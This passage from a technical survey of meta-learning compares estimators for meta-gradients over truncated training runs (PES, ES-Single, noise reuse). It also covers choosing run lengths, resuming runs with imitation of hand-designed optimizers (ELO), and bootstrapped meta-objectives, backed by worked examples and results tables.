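These figures are for the sum over both segments. The term for the first segment alone averages +1 even with PES and ES-Single, because it estimates the gradient of that segment's loss, not the whole run's. If every pair were in its first segment at the same time, the first meta-update would go the wrong way and the second would have to undo it. Li and colleagues avoid this by placing their parallel workers at different, randomly chosen segments, so every meta-update averages over early and late losses.

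### How variance grows with segments and parameters

If the loss is linear or quadratic in the parameters, the variance of ES-Single is $(P+1)\|g\|^2$ regardless of the number of segments in the run. The variance of PES also depends on how the segments' gradients relate to one another. In the simplest case, where no segment affects any later one, the earlier perturbations in the running sum add only noise. Because the sum contains $j$ perturbations by segment $j$, late segments are much noisier than early ones.

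A run of 2,000 steps in segments of 50 has 40 segments. For the 197-parameter optimizer, if the segments' gradients point in unrelated directions, the variance of PES is about 4,000 times the squared length of the total gradient, compared with 198 times for ES-Single. If all 40 gradients are identical, the variance of PES is only about 100 times the squared length. PES uses 40 random directions during the run, while ES-Single uses one, and when the gradients point the same way, this extra averaging outweighs the noise from the running sum.

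PES can also have lower variance than ES-Single when segments affect later ones. If the losses in the two-segment example were $p_1$ and $p_1+p_2$, the true gradient would be 3, and the variance would be 14 for PES and 18 for ES-Single. In the original example, PES in effect estimates a −3 and two +1s separately, and the noise in those estimates remains even though the effects largely cancel.

Vicol and colleagues measured the variance of PES on a tiny recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time, keeping its parameters fixed. As they divided a sequence of 10,000 characters into more segments, the variance fell at first and then grew in proportion to the number of segments. It was highest for random characters, lower for real text, and lowest for one repeated character. In the 2023 comparison, on 1,000 characters, ES-Single's variance stayed constant as the number of segments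 changed, and PES had slightly lower variance at around 10 to 100 segments.

Most current recipes fall in that range, which may help explain why PES is still the standard choice. *Celo* uses PES with 50-step segments, as do the two 2026 recipes described earlier. *GradMetaNet* (2025) does too, estimating meta-gradients from 16 parallel runs of 2,000 or 5,000 steps (40 or 100 segments each). Even in this range, noise limits the meta-learning rate. In *Celo*, rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 worked best for nearly all the optimizers, and meta-training was often unstable at higher or lower rates.

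Li and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about noise reuse, proving that it has the lowest variance of all the estimators in their family, including PES, for any number of segments. The two results differ because Vicol's group adds up the estimates from all the segments of one run, so PES benefits from its fresh perturbations, while Li's group looks at a single estimate from a randomly placed worker. The estimates averaged in one meta-update already come from separate runs with separate perturbations, so drawing new perturbations within a run brings no benefit.

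Noise reuse can also have lower variance than ES on complete runs for the same number of inner steps. If a run has 40 segments, a designer can either complete one pair of runs or advance 40 independent pairs by one segment each. The second option tries 40 random directions instead of one. If every segment's loss has the same gradient, this cuts the variance to a fortieth.

The advantage disappears when the segments' gradients conflict, as they do in the two-segment example, where they are +1 and −2. One pair of complete runs then has a variance of 2. Two randomly placed pairs, which take the same number of inner steps, have a variance of 14.5 with noise reuse and 30.5 with PES. Li and colleagues argue that gradients usually agree in practice, because a change that lowers the loss in one segment will probably lower it in others. This is plausible for an optimizer that still performs poorly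 overall, but less certain for a learning rate, since short-horizon bias arises because early and late losses favour different rates. On their learned-optimizer task, 1,000 randomly placed one-step workers had much lower variance than one pair of complete runs.

### Adding the exact gradient of the current segment

If the inner loss is differentiable, backpropagation through the current segment can compute the diagonal of the table of effects exactly, so PES needs to estimate only the remaining entries. Vicol and colleagues found that this reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 on the character-prediction task.

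The method isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance. In the two-segment example, the combined estimate is $2-3\epsilon_1^2$, whose variance is 18, up from 14. The noise in the first diagonal entry had been cancelling part of the noise in the estimate of −3, and using the exact value removes that cancellation. The method also requires the memory for a backward pass again, and gradients may explode if the segments are long.

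### Experiments with very short segments

The influence-balancing task tests for truncation bias in isolation. At each step, every number in a row of 23 moves halfway towards the next one, and a parameter $\theta$ is added to the first ten numbers and subtracted from the other thirteen. The loss is the squared distance between the first number and 1. Raising $\theta$ initially raises the first number, but once the effects from the rest of the row arrive, that number settles at $-6\theta$. The best value of $\theta$ is therefore $-1/6$, but gradients from short segments push it towards positive values.

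Starting from 0.5, truncated backpropagation moved in the wrong direction with segments of 1 or 10 steps. With 1,000 perturbed copies (500 pairs), PES matched the true gradient almost exactly. ES-Single worked with as few as four copies. The task is unusually hard for PES because the run never ends, so the sum of perturbations never resets.

Vicol and colleagues then tuned the two-parameter MNIST schedule from Wu and colleagues' horizon sweep. The run lasted 5,000 steps, and the meta-objective was the sum of the training losses. With segments of 10 or 100 steps, truncated ES settled on a poor schedule, while PES found the region of the best one. PES also succeeded when the meta-objective was validation accuracy, which backpropagation can't optimize directly. With segments of 10 steps, ES-Single found much the same schedule as PES and stayed close to it, while PES sometimes drifted away.

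The schedule experiment shows that PES removes the bias, but it doesn't show that PES is a practical way to tune two parameters. The experiment used 1,000 perturbed copies, so one pass through the run took as many inner steps as 1,000 full runs with different settings. PES makes more sense when there are more parameters to tune. When Vicol and colleagues tuned 29 settings of a small network, including the number of units in each layer, PES needed only ten copies and beat random search with less compute. ES-Single later improved on that result.

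For learned optimizers, the segments were sometimes even shorter. In 2021, Vicol and colleagues trained a per-weight network to optimize a small image classifier, splitting each 1,000-step run into segments of four steps. PES gave lower losses than truncated ES and varied less between random starting values. In 2023, Vicol and colleagues used 5,000-step runs split into segments of ten steps. Truncated ES failed because of its bias, and PES did poorly because it accumulated noise over 500 segments. ES-Single did much better than both.

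Li and colleagues compared how long each method took to reach a loss that noise reuse reached early in meta-training. The optimizer had 1,762 parameters, and most tests trained a small classifier of clothing images for 1,000 steps.

| Test | PES | ES on complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 times as long | 9 times as long |
| About 11 times as many parameters | 3.8 times | 9.7 times |
| Runs of 10,000 steps | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
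| Convolutional network, segments of 100 steps | More than 2 times | More than 5 times |

In the original test, truncated ES never reached that loss, and four methods based on automatic differentiation did worse than every form of ES. The segments were only one step long, so PES drew 1,000 separate perturbations per run, which put it at a large disadvantage. The last test is closer to normal practice, with ten segments per run, but its figures assume perfect parallel hardware.

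These experiments used small inner networks and evaluated each method by the loss over the horizon it was trained on. The clothing-image test kept the order of the training and validation batches fixed, so it compared estimators on a single repeated problem. The results support choosing noise reuse for runs with hundreds of segments, but they do not show that the resulting optimizers work better on longer runs or new problems.

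### What unbiased estimators do not correct

PES and ES-Single are unbiased only for a smoothed objective. Smoothing a quadratic adds a constant, which leaves the gradient unchanged. For other functions, smoothing can move the minimum because it favours settings whose neighbours also perform well. The two methods also smooth differently, since ES-Single averages over optimizers that keep the same perturbed parameters for a whole run, while PES averages over optimizers whose parameters change between segments.

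The proofs also assume that $\theta$ stays fixed during a run. Updating it after every segment causes the hysteresis described earlier, a bias that more pairs can't remove. Li and colleagues saw little sign of it in their experiments, and noise reuse beat ES on complete runs, even though ES on complete runs avoids this bias. If smaller meta-updates don't reduce the bias enough, a designer can go back to complete runs for the last part of meta-training.

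Variance still grows with the number of optimizer parameters. Li and colleagues recommend ES methods mainly for optimizers with fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and backpropagation for larger ones if the meta-objective is smooth. Memory also limits the size of the inner model, because every perturbed copy needs its own weights and optimizer state. With Adam in single precision, 1,000 copies of a model with a million weights take about 12 gigabytes, and 1,000 copies of a model with 100 million weights would take more than a terabyte.

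None of these estimators corrects for a shortened objective. If the two-segment example ended after the first segment, the meta-objective would be $p_1$ and its gradient +1. PES and ES-Single would both correctly return +1 on average, and meta-training would lower $p$ even though the full run requires a higher value. PES remains unbiased when runs resume from stored states, as in the recipe of Huang and colleagues, as long as the program also stores the running sums.

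With a few dozen segments per run, PES and noise reuse are both reasonable, though noise reuse is simpler to program. With hundreds of segments, the evidence favours noise reuse. Complete runs are worthwhile when they are short or when hysteresis is a problem. In the table below, the bias entries assume that the parameters stay fixed during a run, and those for the ES methods refer to the smoothed objective.

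| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Memory | Meta-updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, complete run | None | Can grow exponentially with run length | Every step of the run, unless recomputed | One per run |
| Backpropagation, segments | Truncation bias | Usually low if segments are short | Every step of a segment | One per segment |
| ES, complete runs | None | Grows with parameters | One model per perturbed run | One per run |
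| Truncated ES | Truncation bias | Grows with parameters | One model per perturbed run | One per segment |
| Mix of ES and backpropagation, segments | Truncation bias | Close to the lower of the two or below it | Every step of a segment, per perturbed run | One per segment |
| PES | None | Grows with parameters and, beyond some point, with segments | One model per perturbed run, plus the sums of perturbations | One per segment |
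| ES-Single or noise reuse | None | Grows with parameters but not with segments | One model per perturbed run, plus the perturbations | One per segment |

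## Choosing run lengths and starting points

PES and noise reuse give the right meta-gradient on average, but only for the inner steps that meta-training reaches. In 2020, Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on runs of up to 10,000 steps, then used it in place of Adam to meta-train new learned optimizers. It did about as well as Adam for the first 10,000 updates and then diverged. A designer therefore has to decide how long to make the inner runs and whether to start every run from fresh weights.

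### Fixed, random and growing lengths

If all runs have the same length, every step up to that length gets an equal share of meta-training. The risk is that the optimizer fits that exact length, as the 100-step schedules of Maclaurin and colleagues did by slowing down over the last ten steps. Many designers instead draw a new length $N$ for each run from a log-uniform distribution:

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N\,\ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}, \qquad N_{\min} < N \le N_{\max}$$

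Every doubling of the length is then equally likely, so runs of 100 to 200 steps are as common as runs of 1,000 to 2,000. The share of runs longer than $n$ steps is $\ln(N_{\max}/n)/\ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})$. With the usual limits of 100 and 2,000, the share longer than 1,000 steps is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 20} = \frac{0.693}{2.996} \approx 0.23$$

Late steps get an even smaller share of the compute, because a long run has to pass through the early steps too.

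| Run lengths | Average length | Runs longer than 1,000 steps | Inner steps spent beyond step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Uniform, 100 to 2,000 | 1,050 | 53% | 25% |
| Log-uniform, 100 to 2,000 | 634 | 23% | 16% |

Under log-uniform sampling, every run includes the first 100 steps, but only about one in 58 continues past step 1,900. None of these choices trains the optimizer on steps beyond 2,000.

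A curriculum starts with short runs and lengthens them as meta-training proceeds. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, run number $j$ lasts

$$N_j = \min\big(N_{\max},\; N_{\text{init}} + \lfloor j/P \rfloor\,\Delta\big)$$

steps, where $P$ is the number of runs between increases and $\Delta$ is the size of each increase. Starting at 100 steps and adding 100 after every 20 runs, for example, brings the length to 2,000 at run 380. The short runs come first because a barely trained optimizer soon drives a long run into regions where the meta-gradient is mostly noise.

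### Longer segments as meta-training proceeds

A curriculum can also lengthen the segments while the runs stay the same length. In 2019, Metz and colleagues ran every inner problem for 10,000 steps and raised the truncation length linearly from 50 to 10,000 over 5,000 meta-updates, shifting each length at random by up to 20 percent. By the end, a segment covered roughly a whole run, so little truncation bias remained. The average segment was about 5,000 steps long, so the 5,000 updates took about a hundred times as much computation as they would have with 50-step segments. They used 128 CPU workers in parallel.

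The resulting optimizer was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, applied to each weight separately. It was meta-trained on the task of training a convolutional network with about 20,000 weights to classify small images from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Metz and colleagues kept 300 of the 1,000 classes for testing. On those classes, an optimizer meta-trained on training loss reduced the training loss faster than tuned hand-designed optimizers but did poorly on test data. A second one, meta-trained on validation loss, reached a lower test loss than the hand-designed optimizers. Both advantages held in elapsed time, even though the learned optimizer processed 177 batches per second on a GPU, compared with 278 for Adam.

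The strongest baseline, Adam with eight tuned settings, came from a search over more than 2,000 combinations that took about 100,000 training runs. When the inner networks used batch normalization, the learned optimizer no longer beat this baseline, although in four of five random starts it beat Adam with only the learning rate tuned. One of these learned optimizers kept its training and test losses steady up to step 100,000, ten times the length of its training runs. But it never fully minimized the training loss, so this result shows stability on long runs more than continued progress.

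To test the curriculum, Metz and colleagues repeated meta-training with segments of fixed length and the same total number of inner steps. Segments of 10 and 100 steps converged poorly, and segments of 1,000 steps gave widely varying results. The 10-step version made a hundred times as many meta-updates as the 1,000-step version, so a shortage of updates can't explain its poor convergence. Truncation bias is the more likely cause, since these experiments did not use PES.

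A year later, Metz and colleagues compared this kind of curriculum with PES. They first trained with segments of 240 to 360 steps until progress stopped, then continued from the best candidates with each method. For the curriculum, they raised the segment length from 300 to 10,000 steps, and doing this over 10,000 updates worked better than over 30,000. PES reached a similar final performance in half the time. Designers who can use PES have little reason to lengthen the segments, but they still have to choose the length of the runs.

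### Longer runs and imitation

In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) lengthened the runs. They worked mainly with the recurrent optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2016, and meta-trained it on a single MNIST classifier with 20 hidden units.

They first tried fixed run lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps and tested the resulting optimizers on runs of 10,000 steps. Extra meta-training often raised the final loss or made the long runs diverge, though less so when the training runs were longer. Wu and colleagues had already warned that better meta-training can produce a worse optimizer if the horizon is too short.

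Their curriculum guards against this by always checking the optimizer on runs longer than those it trains on:

1. Train on runs of 100 steps. After every 100 runs, measure the loss on runs of 200 steps.
2. Make at least three such checks, and continue for as long as the latest check is the best so far.
3. Take the best optimizer and move up one length, training on 200 steps and checking on 500, then training on 500 and checking on 1,000, and so on.
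4. Stop when a new stage brings no improvement in its first three checks, and keep the best optimizer from the stage before.

The final optimizer came from the 500-step stage. On 10,000-step runs, it clearly beat one that had trained on 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. Chen and colleagues report that the curriculum used 360,000 inner steps, compared with 5 million for the other optimizer. Their formula, 300 runs at each of four lengths, gives 540,000, which is still only about a ninth of 5 million. The curriculum changed which steps the optimizer learned from and when meta-training stopped, but the individual meta-gradients still had truncation bias because the segments stayed at 20 steps throughout.

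The paper's other technique is imitation, used in 30 percent of the meta-updates. In these, a hand-designed optimizer (Adam, SGD or Adagrad, chosen at random) carries out the inner run. The learned optimizer receives the same gradients, and the meta-objective is the squared difference between its updates and those of the hand-designed optimizer.

Imitation avoids some of the difficulties of long runs, because the target for each step is available immediately and doesn't depend on losses thousands of steps later. It can also transfer behavior from optimizers that people have tuned for long runs. But pure imitation can't produce anything better than the optimizer it copies.

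The curriculum helped more than imitation on fully connected networks, but imitation helped more on convolutional networks, which were not used to train the optimizer. Combining the two worked best on both, and the 2016 optimizer trained this way reached lower training losses than more elaborate later designs. Chen and colleagues also tried using hand-designed optimizers for some of the steps in a run, without training the learned optimizer to imitate them. This helped less, perhaps because it broke each run into short stretches under different optimizers.

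### Resuming earlier runs

Even with a curriculum, every run begins with fresh weights. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes compute. If $e_n$ is the error in the learned optimizer's update at step $n$, the weights at a later step $m$ differ from the ideal ones by roughly

$$w_m - w_m^{*} \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\, e_n$$

where $C_{n,m}$ describes how an error at step $n$ carries over to step $m$. Few errors have accumulated in the early steps, so the meta-gradients are cleaner there and the optimizer masters that part of training first. Fresh starts nevertheless keep sending it back to the beginning. To learn from a single 50-step segment at step 10,000, meta-training must first work through 200 earlier ones.

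Efficient Long-hOrizon learning (ELO) starts most runs from a point that an earlier run reached. It keeps a single state in a buffer, including the model's weights, the optimizer's memory and the running sums that PES needs. Each new run resumes from this state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts from scratch. The run then continues for between 100 and 2,000 steps, drawn uniformly, and PES computes a meta-gradient after every 50.

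The buffer stores a state from shortly before the hardest part of a run, so that a later run gets another attempt at it. To find that part, ELO gives every step a difficulty score,

$$V_n = \max(0,\; V_{n-1} + \ell_n - \ell_{n-1}), \qquad V_0 = 0$$

and stores the state 50 steps before the highest score. The formula works out to the current loss minus the lowest loss so far. If the losses are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.4, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and the hardest point is the loss of 1.9. Going back 50 steps ensures that the next run passes through the onset of the difficulty.

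With a resume probability of 0.8, a chain lasts five runs on average before a fresh start. If each run began where the last one ended, that would be about 5,250 steps. Some chains last much longer than average. The furthest step reached during meta-training was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a probability of 0.9. Resuming can therefore expose the optimizer to very late stages of training while keeping each run short.

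The proof that PES stays unbiased across resumed runs assumes that the stored step was fixed in advance. In practice, the buffer selects the step by comparing losses that the perturbations have already influenced, which could introduce some bias. Resuming also effectively changes the meta-objective, because it gives late steps more weight than ordinary runs would.

### Blending in a hand-designed optimizer

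A high resume probability exposes an untrained optimizer to long runs before it can make reliable updates. ELO therefore lets a hand-designed expert take part in every run and gradually withdraws it. Let $d^E_n$ and $d^L_n$ be the changes to the weights that the expert and the learned optimizer propose at step $n$, and let $a$ be the learned optimizer's share. The model moves by the weighted mean of the two:

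$$w_{n+1} = w_n + (1-a)\,d^E_n + a\,d^L_n$$

The meta-objective shifts in the same proportion, from imitation to the ordinary loss:

$$(1-a)\Big[0.7\,\big(1-\cos(d^E_n, d^L_n)\big) + 0.3\,\big|\,\|d^E_n\| - \|d^L_n\|\,\big|\Big] + a\,\ell_n$$

The cosine term compares the directions of the two updates, and the other term compares their sizes. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 worked best in a sweep. Separating direction from size gave a lower loss on a small language model than the squared difference did.

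The learned optimizer's share $a$ of each step rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 100,000 meta-updates. At first the expert alone moves the weights, so the learned optimizer's mistakes can't compound. The expert still contributes a tenth of each step at 90,000 meta-updates and stops contributing only at the end.

The best expert depends on what the learned optimizer can compute. AdamW was best for the small per-weight network. Celo2, a learned optimizer by Moudgil and colleagues that also processes whole weight matrices, did best with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that does the same.

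### Results on long runs

Huang and colleagues meta-trained on four image-classification tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images and a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Their per-weight optimizer has two hidden layers of 32 units and 2,402 parameters, compared with 197 in the version described earlier. On one H100 GPU, ELO took 4 hours 23 minutes for this optimizer, 36 percent longer than the standard recipe, and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2, 24 percent longer. Most of the extra time was spent moving data, which should matter less with larger inner problems.

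They then used the results to train two much larger networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ResNet-50, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The figures are top-1 accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Optimizer | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Small network, standard recipe | 32.1% | 65.3% |
| Small network, curriculum and imitation | 67.7% | 71.9% |
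| Small network, ELO | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Celo2, standard recipe | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.4% | 76.1% |

ELO corrected the small network's failure on the transformer, but the network still fell short of AdamW on ResNet-50. Celo2 already did well on long runs and gained only about half a point, so how much ELO helps depends heavily on how badly the base optimizer fails without it.

Huang and colleagues applied a cosine learning-rate schedule to every method and tuned the learning rate for each. The schedule was set to the length of the run, so it would have reduced the updates at the end whatever the optimizer had learned. Their runs therefore don't test whether a learned optimizer can reduce its own updates at the right time.

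In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 models with 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss. All three runs lasted between 18,000 and 20,000 steps, so a longer horizon can't explain why ELO lost its lead. Model size is a likelier explanation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones do.

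### Separating the buffer from imitation

ELO combines a buffer with imitation, so its overall gain doesn't show how much each contributes. The buffer alone, with a high resume probability, made meta-training unstable and produced an optimizer that did poorly on new problems. Imitation alone kept meta-training stable and substantially improved the results, and adding the buffer brought a further gain that grew late in the run. So far, then, the buffer has helped with long horizons only in combination with imitation. Starting with a lower resume probability and raising it as the optimizer improves might also stabilize meta-training.

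On ImageNet, much of ELO's gain seems possible without the buffer. The version with a curriculum and imitation, which trained on runs of up to 10,000 steps, achieved more than four fifths of ELO's gain on the transformer and three quarters of its gain on ResNet-50. The remainder may not all be due to the buffer, because ELO also blends the updates, uses a different imitation loss and draws its run lengths uniformly, whereas the standard recipe draws them log-uniformly.

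*Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers*, a 2025 workshop poster by Huang, Thérien and Belilovsky, describes an earlier form of the method that stored a randomly chosen step from each run and used Adam as the expert. The buffer alone also made meta-training collapse in this version, and imitation prevented the collapse. The meta-training horizon was 1,000 steps, and the tests lasted 10,000.

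| Method | Fully connected network, accuracy | ResNet18, accuracy | Small GPT-2, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.26% | 35.62% | 4.31 |
| Learned, standard recipe | 6.69% | 33.83% | 4.29 |
| Learned, curriculum | 7.77% | 31.96% | 4.44 |
| Learned, buffer and imitation | 8.77% | 36.51% | 4.13 |

Both image tests used ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The curriculum did worse than the standard recipe on two of the three problems, so lengthening the runs is not a reliable remedy. The much better curriculum results of 2026 may be due in large part to the imitation used alongside the curriculum.

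### Signs of trouble

When Huang and colleagues used the buffer alone, errors accumulated until the inner loss grew exponentially late in the run. Noise then dominated the meta-gradients, and in severe cases meta-training collapsed. A designer can watch for this in three places:

- **The size of the meta-gradient.** It was much larger with the buffer alone than with the full method. The designer should record it before any clipping, which would hide the growth. In 2020, Metz and colleagues had to clip every component at 0.1, because without clipping the variance was much larger and meta-training made no progress.
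- **The signal-to-noise ratio.** If the average difference in loss between the paired runs of PES is small compared with its random variation, the meta-updates mostly follow noise. Averaging over more pairs helps, as does keeping the runs shorter until the optimizer improves.
- **The loss late in the longest runs.** An average over all steps can look healthy while the last part of each run is diverging, particularly if most runs are short. Plotting the loss against the step number makes this visible.

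If these signs appear, a lower maximum length may work better. Huang and colleagues tried curriculum limits of 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the lower limit was more stable and gave better results on the large problems. Continuing with several candidates is also worthwhile, because Metz and colleagues found that optimizers that performed equally well after training on short segments did not respond equally well to longer ones, for reasons they could not identify.

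The test used to choose these settings can be too short. Huang and colleagues first compared resume probabilities on a small image classifier trained for 10,000 steps, where 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained for 19,074 steps, larger values were better, and they chose 0.8 based on that run. Their result on this GPT-2 model is therefore not an independent test of the setting. The two problems differ in more than length, but a designer who relied on the image classifier alone would have chosen 0.1, and meta-training would never have got much beyond step 5,000.

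## Changing the objective instead of the horizon

Longer unrolls take more compute and can make meta-training unstable. Several groups have kept unrolls short and changed how they score them. Some add information about the later run to the short-run score, and others try to remove the noise that makes a short run misleading.

### Final loss and average loss

The simplest choice is between the loss at the last step and the average loss over all steps. The average includes the loss at every step, so a schedule scores better if it removes noise early and keeps it low. The final loss is measured only at the last step, so a schedule can leave the loss high for most of the run without penalty.

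The two can disagree even when the horizon covers the whole run. For the 1,000-step example with a steep, noisy direction and a shallow, noiseless one, the recursion gives these excess losses:

| Schedule | Average, all steps | Average, last 100 steps | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Constant rate of 0.175 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Hold at 1, then decay | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

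The average loss over all steps ranks the greedy schedule above late decay, although the greedy run ends with a far higher loss. Averaging over only the last 100 steps gives the same ranking as the final loss. In a real network, that average would also depend less on the random choice of a single batch.

Switching to the final loss does not help if the horizon is too short. Over the first ten steps of the example, the greedy schedule does better on both measures, with a final loss of 0.53 against 0.91 and an average loss of 0.59 against 0.95. The final loss can even make an optimizer worse on longer runs, because it encourages a decay just before the horizon, as in the 100-step schedules of Maclaurin and colleagues. The final loss suits designers who have the compute for complete runs, as VeLO's designers did, and users who know when their run will end. The average loss is safer for users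 who may stop at any time.

### Sharing one setting across many steps

Scoring only the end of a long run makes the meta-gradient noisy, which is why Micaelli and Storkey make neighbouring steps share one learning rate. Sharing averages the meta-gradients of those steps, but it introduces a bias if the steps need different rates. For $W$ steps that share a rate, they prove a bound on the mean squared error of the meta-gradient:

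$$\text{MSE}_W \;\le\; \frac{1+c(W-1)}{W}\,\text{MSE}_1 + \varepsilon^2\,\frac{W^2-1}{12}$$

Here $c$ is the largest correlation between the meta-gradients of any two steps, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the true meta-gradient changes from one step to the next. Suppose the error without sharing is 0.25, $c$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.002. Sharing across 50 steps then lowers the bound to about 0.006. Sharing across 200 steps raises it to about 0.015, because the added bias outweighs the further reduction in noise. In a test with runs of 250 steps, the measured error was also lowest with sharing across 50 steps.

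To save memory, Micaelli and Storkey carry the derivatives forward during training, as in the recursion for $u_t$, instead of backpropagating. Memory use does not depend on the length of the run but grows with the number of settings. For their 16-layer network, a 12-gigabyte GPU could hold about 1,000 settings.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the method tuned seven learning rates, one momentum and one weight decay. It took three hours to match the best known settings, while the next best method, a black-box search called BOHB, took 60 hours. Sharing hyperparameters across steps is therefore a good way to fit a schedule without shortening the horizon. It offers less to someone training a learned optimizer, because the optimizer's parameters already act at every step of the run.

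### Bootstrapped targets

In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021), the meta-objective rewards a short unroll for getting closer to where a longer one would have led. Each meta-update has four steps:

1. Train the inner model for $K$ steps with the current update rule, keeping what backpropagation needs. Call the resulting weights $w_K(\theta)$.
2. Continue with the same rule for $L-1$ more steps, then take one ordinary gradient step on the loss. The weights reached are the target, $\tilde w$.
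3. Treat the target as a constant, so that no gradient flows through the extra steps.
4. Change $\theta$ so that the first $K$ steps end closer to the target:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu\big(\tilde w,\; w_K(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the meta-learning rate and $\mu$ is the matching distance, which can be the squared distance between the two sets of weights. For models that output probabilities, Flennerhag and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ. If $L$ is 1, $\mu$ is the squared distance between the weights, and the gradient step has size one half, the method reduces to the ordinary meta-gradient.

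The last gradient step keeps the target tied to the loss. Without it, an update rule that never moved the weights would match its own target perfectly. In the experiments, using the learned rule for all $L$ steps could derail meta-training.

Flennerhag and colleagues also prove that a meta-update can lower the loss. Their clearest case uses a target that lies a small distance from $w_K$, in the direction in which an ordinary meta-update would move it. If $\eta$ is the step size used to build this target, the loss after $K$ steps changes by

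$$\ell\big(w_K(\theta_{\text{new}})\big) - \ell\big(w_K(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; -\frac{\beta}{\eta}\,\mu(\tilde w, w_K)$$

This requires a noiseless loss, sufficiently small $\beta$ and $\eta$, and a differentiable, convex matching distance whose minimum is zero. With a suitable target, the improvement is at least as large as that from an ordinary meta-gradient. But the improvement is in the loss after $K$ steps, which is the short-horizon objective itself. The noiseless assumption also removes most of the bias in the quadratic model. The guarantee therefore shows that the method optimizes well, but it is not evidence for a longer horizon.

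### How far a target extends the horizon

The two-direction example shows when a distant target can correct the bias. Let the learning rate $\alpha$ be the only meta-parameter, with $K=1$, the squared distance between weights, and fresh batches for the $L$ extra steps. Each direction then pushes the learning rate up or down by an amount proportional to

$$\big[1-(1-\alpha h)^L\big]\;h\,\big[(1-\alpha h)A - \alpha h\sigma^2\big]$$

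Suppose that the rate is 0.1, the steep direction has settled at its noise floor and the shallow distance is still 10. Over the full 1,000 steps, a higher constant rate would be better. The bootstrapped meta-gradient pushes as follows:

| Extra steps, $L$ | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −0.034 | 0.010 | −0.024 |
| 100 | −0.053 | 0.095 | 0.042 |

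The total becomes positive at about 54 extra steps, so a target ten steps away is too close to help. The push from the steep direction levels off once the extra steps have erased its noise, while the shallow direction keeps adding to the distance because it continues to move the same way.

The result also depends on the matching distance. If the distance weights each direction by its curvature, the total stays negative however large $L$ is. A very distant target lies at the minimum, apart from noise, and the curvature-weighted distance from the minimum is twice the excess loss, so matching such a target brings back the greedy objective. The KL divergence between two similar models is roughly a curvature-weighted distance, so a designer who uses it to correct learning rates can't assume that it will lengthen the horizon.

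Most of the evidence for bootstrapping comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Flennerhag and colleagues changed the meta-objective of STACX, an agent that tunes its own settings with a meta-gradient through one update. They trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds. Scores are medians, and 100 percent is human level.

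| Meta-objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient | about 350% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=1$, matching actions | about 500% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=1$, matching actions and value estimates | about 520% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=4$ | about 610% |

The first bootstrapped version used the same data as the original agent and looked no further ahead, so its 150-point gain did not come from a longer horizon. The last version also used extra data and a different limit on gradient size. In a separate breakdown, Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the total gain, or roughly 80 of the 260 points, to the larger $L$ and the rest to better-behaved meta-gradients.

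A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the horizon. An agent in a grid world collected two kinds of item, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 100,000 steps. Meta-training adjusted how strongly the agent favoured random exploration. Longer unrolls did not clearly help ordinary meta-gradients. Backpropagating through one update and bootstrapping over seven more worked better than an ordinary meta-gradient through eight updates. But bootstrapping over very many updates hurt performance, because the agent then adapted too slowly to the swaps.

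The extra steps take less computation than a longer unroll because they need no backward pass. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (Tack, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to find starting weights for neural fields, networks that each store one image, video or sound. The first $K$ steps use only the most informative part of the data, and the target comes from $L$ further steps on all of it. On a set of face images, reconstruction quality was 40.6 decibels, compared with 38.3 for the previous best method. That gain is for the whole method, including the selection of data. Starting weights also differ from a learning-rate schedule because they act only at the beginning of the run.

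### Value estimates in place of a longer run

Reinforcement learning has its own way of scoring a short stretch of experience. The agent learns a value function $V$, which predicts the total future reward from a given state. The score for $n$ steps adds this prediction to the rewards already received:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_n + \gamma^n V(S_n)$$

The discount $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count, and $S_n$ is the state after $n$ steps. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted total is 100. If the agent observes 20 steps, the observed rewards supply about 18 of this and the value estimate supplies the other 82.

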